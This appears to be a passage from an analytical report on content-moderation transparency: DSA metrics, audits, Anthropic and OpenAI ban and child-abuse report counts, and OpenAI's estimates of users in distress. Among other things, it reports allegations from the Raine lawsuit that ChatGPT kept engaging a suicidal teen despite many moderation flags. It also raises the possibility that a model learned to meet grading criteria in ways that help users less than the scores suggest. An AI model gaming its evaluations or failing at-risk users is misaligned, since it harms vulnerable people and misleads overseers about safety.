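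Trujillo and colleagues report the figure without any explanation from YouTube. Google's previous report, *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), published that August, may help explain it. In that report, YouTube wrote that automated systems detect "the overwhelming majority of violative content". To indicate how well they work, it gave the violative view rate, its estimate of the share of views that go to violating videos. That rate was 0.14% to 0.15% in the second quarter of 2025, and 0.15% is 0.0015 as a decimal. YouTube may have put a similar figure in the recall field of the new template. If so, a desirably low view rate would have been presented as very poor recall. This is only a guess based on two similar numbers from different periods.

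### Figures that describe different things

The same formula applies to the other platforms. The last column of this table shows the share of test items that would have to break the rules for a platform's three figures to be consistent. These shares are approximate because some platforms seem to have rounded their figures to two decimal places.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
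|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 1% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 3–11% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | About 75% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | About 96% |
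| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | Impossible |

If TikTok's three figures belong together, they imply that 96% of the test items broke its rules, far more than anyone would expect among all posts. TikTok probably measured them on items that it already suspected or had already removed. Its recall of 93.8% would then leave out every violation that never aroused suspicion. Facebook's figures imply a much more realistic mix, and its recall is 52%. The difference in recall could come entirely from the choice of test items, so ranking the two platforms by recall could be misleading.

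Snapchat's reported recall of 95%, precision of 94% and accuracy of 84% can't all describe one set of items. With that recall, the filter would catch 950 of every 1,000 violating items and miss 50. With that precision, the 950 correct flags would come with about 61 false ones, making 111 errors in total. Accuracy could not fall below about 89%, even if nearly every item on Snapchat broke the rules. Rounding is too small to explain the difference between that and 84%. Snapchat may have measured the three on different data or defined them in its own way. Its parent company, Snap, replaced its February 2026 report with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, and the figures could come from either version.

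Facebook's recall can't be compared directly with the leaked estimates from 2021, in which staff thought the company was removing 3% to 5% of hate speech. The new figure is roughly ten times higher, but it covers all kinds of violations, including easier ones, and the public can't check how Facebook identified the violations that its systems missed.

Platforms were also supposed to break these metrics down by language, because a filter that works well in English may fail in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves by placing LinkedIn in both groups.

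### What has improved since 2023

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined all 353.12 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They found that platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, that the structure didn't fully suit the platforms' needs, and that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies, and still did two years later. The volume has hardly changed, from about 3.5 million statements a day in late 2023 to 3.4 million in late 2025.

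In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) looked more closely at Instagram's first four reports under the Act. They distinguished internal consistency (whether the numbers within a report add up), external consistency (whether a report matches other records) and historical consistency (whether successive reports are comparable).

Instagram had trouble with all three. Its first report gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but only 4.9 million were in named categories. The other 71.4 million were unspecified "other violations". The second report introduced a spam category, which accounted for 29.6 million of 37.0 million removals, so much of the earlier remainder may have been spam. By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder was only about 2% of the total. But the total had fallen to 6.8 million, less than a tenth of the first report's figure, and Instagram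 didn't explain why. It may have removed less, received less spam or counted differently.

For external consistency, Sekwenz and colleagues compared account terminations, shown here in millions:

| Instagram report | Terminations in report | Terminations in database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.51 | 0.11 | 9.40 |
| Second | 15.36 | 9.04 | 6.32 |
| Third | 17.99 | 12.56 | 5.43 |
| Fourth | 18.46 | 23.72 | −5.26 |

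The first row means little because the database had only just opened. The remaining rows do not clearly show the two sources converging, since the gap in the fourth period is nearly as large as the one before and runs in the opposite direction. Terminology may explain part of the discrepancy, because Instagram's reports refer to terminated accounts, while its database entries often refer to restricted accounts, which could include temporary suspensions.

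Instagram's figures in the database and in its own report agreed more closely in the second half of 2025, with a gap of about 5% in own-initiative actions. That category is broader than account terminations, so the small gap doesn't prove that the older discrepancy is gone. The standard templates have more clearly helped by making platforms' metrics easier to compare. Before them, Instagram published the share of automated decisions that it later overturned (8.4%), while TikTok published an accuracy of 98.6%, and the two could not be compared. Platforms now use the same labels for their metrics and publish them in machine-readable files, which Trujillo and colleagues needed to compare eight platforms so systematically.

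The templates have done less to make the data meaningful. A common format makes errors easier to find but doesn't correct them. More than 75% of Meta's statements and all of Pinterest's list the content type as "other". Pinterest also filed about two statements per monthly user, up from half a statement in the early data, and Trujillo and colleagues could not explain the increase.

### What the statutory auditors checked

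The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. This goes further than EY's voluntary examination of Meta's figures in 2022, because the auditor must give an opinion on each legal obligation and the platform must respond publicly.

EY also audits Google. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY examined 352 obligations across five services, including YouTube, for the year to 31 May 2025. It found that Google had complied with 331 (94%) in all material respects and reached a negative conclusion on the other 21. All five services still received a negative overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion is enough for one under the audit rules.

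Google objected that this standard exaggerates minor faults, and some of the examples support that objection. Google Shopping failed one obligation because it hadn't published a summary of its policy on product ratings. YouTube failed another because 24 of its 33 sets of terms weren't available in every official EU language. An overall "negative" is therefore very weak evidence about whether a service is safe. The 94% figure is only slightly more informative, since it gives a missing summary the same weight as a failure to assess serious risks.

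Transparency reporting was one of the weaker areas. EY made a recommendation to Google about Article 42(2), which covers reporting on moderation staff and on accuracy in each language. The accounting firm KPMG, which also performs these audits, compared audit reports across the industry and listed transparency reporting among the recurring problems. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, EY's 2024 audit of Instagram judged Meta's moderation systems largely adequate. But it found that Instagram's event logging made it difficult to confirm that the database was complete, and that Instagram had no fully standard process for reconciling the database with its reports.

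For the obligations that Google describes in detail, EY required suitable controls to operate for at least 95% of the year and allowed an error of up to 5%. Of the own-initiative counts for late 2025, only YouTube's advertising figures would meet the same 5% limit, and Instagram's would narrowly miss it. The limit was not designed for that comparison, but it roughly indicates how far most platforms are from ordinary accounting standards.

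Even a perfect audit result would not show whether a platform's filters work well. The Act requires a platform to publish its recall but sets no minimum, so a platform could comply with the reporting duty while its filters missed nearly everything. EY's audit period also ended a month before the half-year in which YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015, so its conclusions don't cover that figure.

### What agreement between the accounts proves

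Suppose the million items in the YouTube example were real, and the platform filed 19 statements of reasons and reported 19 actions. The two accounts would agree, but both would include the three harmless items that the filter flagged and omit the 10,798 violations that it missed. Their agreement would show that the platform kept consistent records, but not that its decisions were correct or that the filter found most of the harmful content.

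A match between a platform's database entries and its own report is fairly weak evidence that either is accurate, because the same company produces both. They will still match if a logging error affects them equally. A company that wanted to pass the check could also generate both from one table without improving its moderation. Merging the two processes would be sensible, but a match would then be less informative than one between records that different teams compile separately.

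An outsider learns more from a mismatch than from a match. When X reports 20.87 million actions and the database has none of them, at least one of the two records must be incomplete or follow different rules, and a regulator can ask which. The comparison is therefore better at exposing bad reporting than at confirming good reporting, and it takes the outsider very little effort.

Outside data can reveal errors even when a platform's database entries and its own reports agree. Trujillo and colleagues checked the platforms' user numbers against official statistics. YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Even after they added every business and the average number of foreign tourists to the population, YouTube's figure was 65% too high. Google said it might have overcounted because it is difficult to recognise one person across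 several devices, although the figures referred to signed-in users.

No official statistic measures how much harmful content a platform carries, so checking recall requires a sample of everything users post, including what the platform left up. Wei and colleagues showed in a case study of part of Reddit that this is feasible. They sampled posts by risk group, much as YouTube does for its violative view rate, so people had to label far fewer of them. The Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. This could include the content behind individual decisions, which would be enough to check precision but not recall.

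## Account bans and child-abuse reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers publish less about enforcement than the large platforms do, and much of what they publish is voluntary. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report how many reports of child sexual abuse they send to the authorities. Outsiders can check the number of abuse reports against the count published by the organisation that receives them, but they cannot check the number of bans.

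### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic updates its ban figures every six months on its Transparency Hub. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It also reports how many appeals it received from banned users and how many bans it overturned.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
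|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither of the last two columns (10.6% and 0.37% for early 2026) measures the rate at which Anthropic bans people by mistake.

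The share of appeals that succeed probably overstates how often bans are mistaken, because someone who used Claude to run a scam has little reason to appeal. The share of all bans overturned on appeal has the opposite problem. It counts every ban that nobody appealed as correct, but some people with a good case will have given up or opened another account.

Users did not appeal about 11 million of the bans in early 2026. If mistakes were as common among those bans as among the appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. If none of them were mistakes, it wrongly banned 42,000. Both figures assume that Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, though it was reviewing its own decisions. A developer that rejected every appeal would have no overturned bans to report, even if many of its bans were mistakes.

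The change in the success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans is more informative than the rate itself. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, while the number of appeals per ban hardly changed. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more lenient on appeal, or started banning people for reasons that are easier to disprove.

### What could explain an eightfold rise

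Anthropic does not explain on the page why bans rose from 1.45 million to 11.4 million. Changes between earlier versions of the page may explain part of the increase. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it banned accounts for violating its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with its models. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts the countries where people may use its products.

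Bans more than doubled, from 690,000 to 1.45 million, when the description widened. Anthropic may have started banning people for the added reasons, started counting such bans, or only described its existing practice more fully. The wording was the same in July 2026, so another change in the listed rules doesn't explain the eightfold rise in bans that followed, though stricter enforcement of the region policy could.

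Some of the banned accounts were used in organised attempts to copy Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Even if Anthropic banned all of these accounts in early 2026, they would make up only 0.2% of its bans in that period. There may have been other campaigns that Anthropic didn't describe.

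User growth must have contributed, but the page doesn't give the number of accounts. Growth alone is unlikely to be the explanation, because if Anthropic had grown to eight times as many users of the same kind and treated them the same way, the share of successful appeals should have stayed near 3%.

Stricter or faster detection could also have raised the count, partly because Anthropic counts accounts rather than people. Suppose a spammer needs one working account at all times and replaces it whenever Anthropic bans it. The spammer loses about six accounts in half a year if detection takes 30 days, and about 60 if it takes three. That increase comes from better protection, with no change in the number of spammers. The count would rise just as much if Anthropic weakened its protection by making it easier to open accounts in bulk.

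Child abuse can account for only a very small share of the bans. Anthropic made about 15,000 reports of it in early 2026, so even if each report had led to a separate ban, those would make up about one ban in 760.

A breakdown of the bans by reason would resolve most of this uncertainty. If nearly all were for using Claude from an unsupported country, the 11.4 million would have little to do with dangerous uses of the model, whereas a large share for cyberattacks would be alarming. Readers can also infer little from a ban about what the company did next, since it can ban a user without referring them to the police.

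### Abuse reports and the organisation that counts them

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and makes the reports available to the police. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but doesn't require them to look for it.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-abuse reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It gives no total for banned accounts. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) gives a figure of 75,027 reports for the first half of 2025, about 80 times the number in the first half of 2024. OpenAI attributed that rise to more capacity for reviewing cases, more products that accept images and more users. None of these factors means that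 a given user had become more likely to upload abuse material.

Anthropic's count has also risen steeply, and the company changed its detection methods and the unit it counts in over the same period. Hash matching, which appears in every row of the table, compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A classifier can also detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

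| Period | Count | Unit | Detection methods described |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| January–June 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| July–December 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

For early 2026, Anthropic splits its reports into 12,614 from hash matching, 2,018 from the classifier for new material and 193 for other offences such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, 254 short of the stated total. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which is under 2% and may come from a category that the page omits. The split suggests that the new classifier was not the main cause of the increase, because it accounts for only about one report in eight.

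NCMEC publishes an annual list of how many reports each company sent, so anyone can compare a company's own count with it. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, did this for seven companies that disclosed their own counts, including Google, Microsoft, Reddit and Snap. In 25 of the 27 pairs of annual figures, the two counts were within 5% of each other.

The company's figure was lower than NCMEC's in 16 pairs, higher in five and identical in six. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least 16 of the 21 differing figures would be low only about 1.3% of the time. Grimm suspects that companies have an incentive to look safe, but the average shortfall was 1.2%, excluding the two outliers. Most platforms' entries in the EU database matched their own reports much less closely.

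The largest mismatch was at Pornhub, where NCMEC counted about three times as many reports for 2020 as the company did. Pornhub said it had submitted the same reports several times out of caution. Grimm also noticed that Discord's figures were far below NCMEC's. Discord had labelled a chart as reports to NCMEC, but explained in a note in the text that the chart counted distinct accounts. The published number was therefore 34% to 83% of the number of reports, depending on the period. Grimm missed the note at first, and a careful reader without NCMEC's list could easily have missed it too.

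The same comparison is possible for AI developers. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists 329 reports from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and NCMEC has also published a list for 2025. OpenAI gives its figures in reports, so a reader can add its two half-year figures and compare the total with NCMEC's. Anthropic counted pieces of content in 2025 and has since switched to reports, so its figures can't be checked this way until NCMEC publishes its list for 2026. The switch makes Anthropic's figures easier to check, but they can no longer be compared with its earlier ones.

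As with the EU database, a match would not show how much abuse material a company missed. Apple made 267 reports in 2023, while WhatsApp, which can't read its users' encrypted messages, made 1.4 million. According to Grimm, Apple doesn't scan for such material, so its low number isn't evidence that its services contain little of it. OpenAI's count was about eight times Anthropic's in early 2026, but OpenAI may have more users, receive more images or search more thoroughly, so the difference doesn't show which company's users cause more harm.

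### Bundled, duplicate and useless reports

OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or file, and its total includes supplements that add information to serious cases, so the number of reports isn't a count of crimes, offenders or images. OpenAI can also count a file more than once if it appears in different accounts.

Bundling has the opposite effect because it combines many incidents in one report. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report Says About Child Safety* puts the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million, only 19% below the number of reports in 2023. Bundling may therefore account for more than half of the apparent fall.

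Many of the reported files are duplicates. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025, 48% were unique, as were 28% of the videos, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. People keep sharing the same recordings for years, so a count of files mostly measures how much the material circulates.

The worst distortion so far came from Amazon's reports. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports linked to generative AI, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times reported the total under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that a Bloomberg investigation in January 2026 clarified the figure. Amazon had been scanning its training data and reporting matches with known abuse images, and none of its 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material.

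Many of Amazon's reports probably didn't concern abuse material. Amazon said it deliberately set a low threshold for matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The misunderstanding lasted six months, partly because NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, for abuse images in training data and for text prompts asking for such images. A few sentences of explanation from Amazon or a better form from NCMEC could have prevented the confusion.

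The police could not act on the reports either. Amazon AI Services sent more than a million in 2025 as a whole, and NCMEC told the US senator Chuck Grassley that none was actionable, according to The Washington Times (2026). The reports did not identify suspects or locations. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

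NCMEC's total for AI-related reports depends heavily on whether it includes Amazon's. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 1.5 million reports for 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon. An August 2026 copy of the page, titled *Generative AI*, gives more than 400,000 for the same year, apparently because NCMEC had left out Amazon's reports. Only about 7,000 reports were of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material. About 175,000 more involved users who uploaded a file and tried to alter it or make new material from it. In over 133,000 cases, the reporting company had provided too little information for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI.

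A recipient of reports can also judge their quality. NCMEC named 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and, in more than half of them, left out the information needed to determine where the offence took place. The list includes Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies and X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok. OpenAI made far more than 100 reports and isn't on the list, so at least half of its reports must have met the low standard of including this information. Anthropic isn't on the list either.

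NCMEC also checks some of the companies' labels. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. This is a much stronger check than comparing totals, because NCMEC's staff looked at the material itself. Nobody outside Anthropic checks its bans in a similar way.

### The developers' reports under EU law

Both companies also report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which was written for services that host or find content and fits chatbots badly. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. It also includes web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked at Anthropic's request. A reader therefore can't use the report to check the worldwide ban total. Anthropic says the EU's templates don't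 always suit a service like Claude.ai.

OpenAI's report for 2025 has a wider scope. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, it covers ChatGPT and its search function, customised versions of ChatGPT (GPTs), the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, all for users in the EU. OpenAI received no orders under the Act that year from EU governments to remove illegal content or provide information.

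OpenAI's counting rules also affect its figures. If it removes something and also closes the account, it counts two actions. It lists warnings to users under suspensions because the template apparently has no better place for them, so someone who read only the data tables would think OpenAI had suspended people it had merely warned.

OpenAI's response times are also easy to misread, because the figure for each broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. If a category had two subcategories, one with 10,000 cases and a median of one hour and the other with a single case that took 99 hours, OpenAI would report 50 hours for the category.

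In its previous report, for 2024, OpenAI says that an automated system tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and that repeated misuse can lead to termination. It says that the violations typically come from manual review and that a person handles any appeal. When a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child abuse, a moderator checks it before OpenAI reports it, which should prevent false positives on the scale of Amazon's.

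The Act requires an error indicator, and OpenAI's 2024 report gave a 42% improvement in its moderation classifier on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision–recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that summarises a classifier's precision and recall across all thresholds. The report doesn't give either version's score. If the 42% is a relative increase, the old version scored at most 0.70, since the new one can't exceed 1. The new score could be 0.5 or 0.95, and neither would show how many users OpenAI had wrongly penalised.

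The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest category. OpenAI will have to produce the same half-yearly reports and undergo the same independent audits as the largest platforms. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic has calculated that its EU user numbers are well below the threshold of 45 million a month, so these duties don't apply to it.

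### What the industry asks of itself

*Transparency reporting for generative AI* is voluntary guidance for AI developers from the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse and is funded by its member companies. It recommends that every company publish how much abuse material it identified and acted on, how many accounts it acted on, and how many reports it made to outside authorities. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon among its examples of companies with robust reporting.

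The guidance also encourages developers to report separately what they found in training data and what came from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Doing so would have prevented the misreading of Amazon's 380,000 reports. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives these breakdowns on its main transparency page. Anthropic separates its reports by detection method, but it doesn't say how many of its bans were for child abuse.

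Developers may also publish the number of prompts that led to a refusal or a closed conversation. This would be an activation count, with the same ambiguity as other activation counts. The Tech Coalition asks companies to explain how they compile their metrics and what the numbers mean in practice, which would help readers interpret the count. But it doesn't ask for false positive rates or estimates of how much abuse material a company's filters missed.

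## ChatGPT conversations about suicide and violence: estimates, flags and what followed

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent, psychosis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These figures measure how common the signs are, whereas bans and abuse reports show what a developer did about misuse. Social media companies publish similar prevalence estimates for harmful posts, but in OpenAI's estimates the person at risk is the user. Lawsuits over a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting describe what OpenAI did and didn't do after its systems detected warning signs.

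### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The table shows the estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes about 800 million weekly users, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
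| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one category, so the total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

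For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Readers therefore can't combine the two to work out how many such messages an affected person sends.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should respond to them. It reviewed its definitions with outside mental health experts and analysed real ChatGPT traffic. The announcement doesn't say how many conversations OpenAI examined, how it chose them or whether people checked the labels. Both these estimates and YouTube's violative view rate have the weakness of relying on the company's own labels, but YouTube at least described its sampling.

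OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. A later rise or fall could therefore come from a new method, as with Meta's prevalence figures.

### How many of the 1.2 million are real

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

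The announcement gives neither the precision nor the recall of the detection system, and it doesn't say whether OpenAI corrected the published shares for errors. If 0.15% is simply the share of users that the system flagged for suicidal intent, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true number for any assumed error rates:

| Unaffected users wrongly flagged | True number if recall is 80% | True number if recall is 50% |
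|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 0.05% | 1.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 0.10% | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.14% | 100,000 | 160,000 |

OpenAI would publish the same 0.15% in all eight cases. Even if the system wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 unaffected users, those false positives would make up about two-thirds of the people it flagged.

Counting users instead of messages can make this worse. If one flagged message puts someone in the total, a person who sends 20 messages a week has 20 chances to be wrongly flagged. If errors were independent, wrongly flagging about one message in 13,000 would produce the whole 0.15%. Real errors probably cluster among certain users, such as novelists and nurses, which would weaken the effect.

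The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out people who never mention their intentions to ChatGPT. Even the lowest number in the table is 100,000 people a week, which shows that the problem is large, but the estimate is much too imprecise to show whether the problem is growing by, say, 20% a year.

### The claimed fall in undesired responses

OpenAI's headline claim was that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It gave three kinds of evidence:

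| | Fall in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August 2025 | Acceptable responses on hard test cases, old and new GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The falls in bad responses in real traffic are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how common those responses were before. If 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent had been getting a bad response each week, a 65% fall would have reduced their number from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% had, the number would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200. The test results don't show how common bad responses were either, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and says the error rates don't represent ordinary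 traffic.

The choice of difficult cases may also exaggerate the improvement. If OpenAI picked conversations on which the old model had failed, almost any new model would do better on them, partly by luck. OpenAI also uses its taxonomies to teach the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to meet the grading criteria in ways that help users less than the scores suggest.

As a more independent check, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. This doesn't directly confirm the 65% to 80%, because they used a different baseline and different conversations. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, though in the announcement it describes those who graded its tests as independent.

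The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. How good that is depends on how many responses they labelled unacceptable. If two clinicians each labelled half the responses unacceptable at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If they each labelled a fifth unacceptable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better.

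Random disagreement, however, would make the improvement look smaller. Suppose bad responses really fell from 40% to 15%, a drop of 63%, and each clinician misjudged, at random, 15% of the good responses and 15% of the bad ones. Any two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, and they would report a fall from 43% to 25.5%, a drop of 41%. So the disagreement is no reason to think that OpenAI exaggerated. A bias that the clinicians shared would be more worrying, and the agreement rate can't reveal one.

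Outside critics have focused on how OpenAI tested earlier models. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing the company over their son's death, cite its own results for GPT-4o. The model scored 100% on a single-prompt test of self-harm instructions but 73.5% on a later test that used multi-turn conversations. The Raines argue that the first score created an illusion of safety, since people in distress tend to have long conversations.

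OpenAI had conceded in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines first sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. In October it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. That is the right kind of test, but OpenAI wrote and graded it.

### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in those conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The number of activations counted in the same conversations therefore depends on the confidence threshold.

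According to the complaint, flags on Adam's messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI's published estimates would barely have reflected this, because Adam would count as one affected user in a given week whether the system flagged two of his messages or 20. The share of messages might not have shown the change either, because his use of ChatGPT also rose, from a few dozen chats a day in January to over 300 by April. The flagged share of his own messages may have stayed at around 1% while his condition worsened.

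OpenAI's live system may not have produced these scores at the time. The Raines say it did, but for at least one score they cite the Moderation API, a version of the classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If their lawyers ran the conversations through that tool afterwards, the scores would show what the classifier could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI could have seen while Adam was alive.

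The classifier also missed the last image Adam uploaded, on the day he died. It scored the image 0% for self-harm risk, although his parents describe it as clear evidence of what he intended. They quote OpenAI's documentation as giving the classifier an accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm. As with YouTube's accuracy figure, that means little when such content is so rare. If it appears in 0.05% of messages, as OpenAI later estimated, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

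The Raines mainly allege that OpenAI detected the danger and did nothing effective about it. They say the company could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but it never stopped any of them. By contrast, they say, ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. If so, the 377 flags led to no blocks partly because the rules no longer required any.

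OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 court answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that the full chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

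The parents cite the number of flags in Adam's conversations as evidence that OpenAI knew, and OpenAI cites the number of referrals in the same conversations as evidence that it tried to help. Both counts can be correct, but neither can settle the dispute, which depends on what else ChatGPT told Adam between the referrals and how it affected him.

OpenAI changed its safeguards after the Raines sued. It acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content it should have blocked. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to name a trusted contact, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard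 ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

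### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and brother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Less than two weeks after the shooting, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

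In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's version of events (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. After the police named the perpetrator, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

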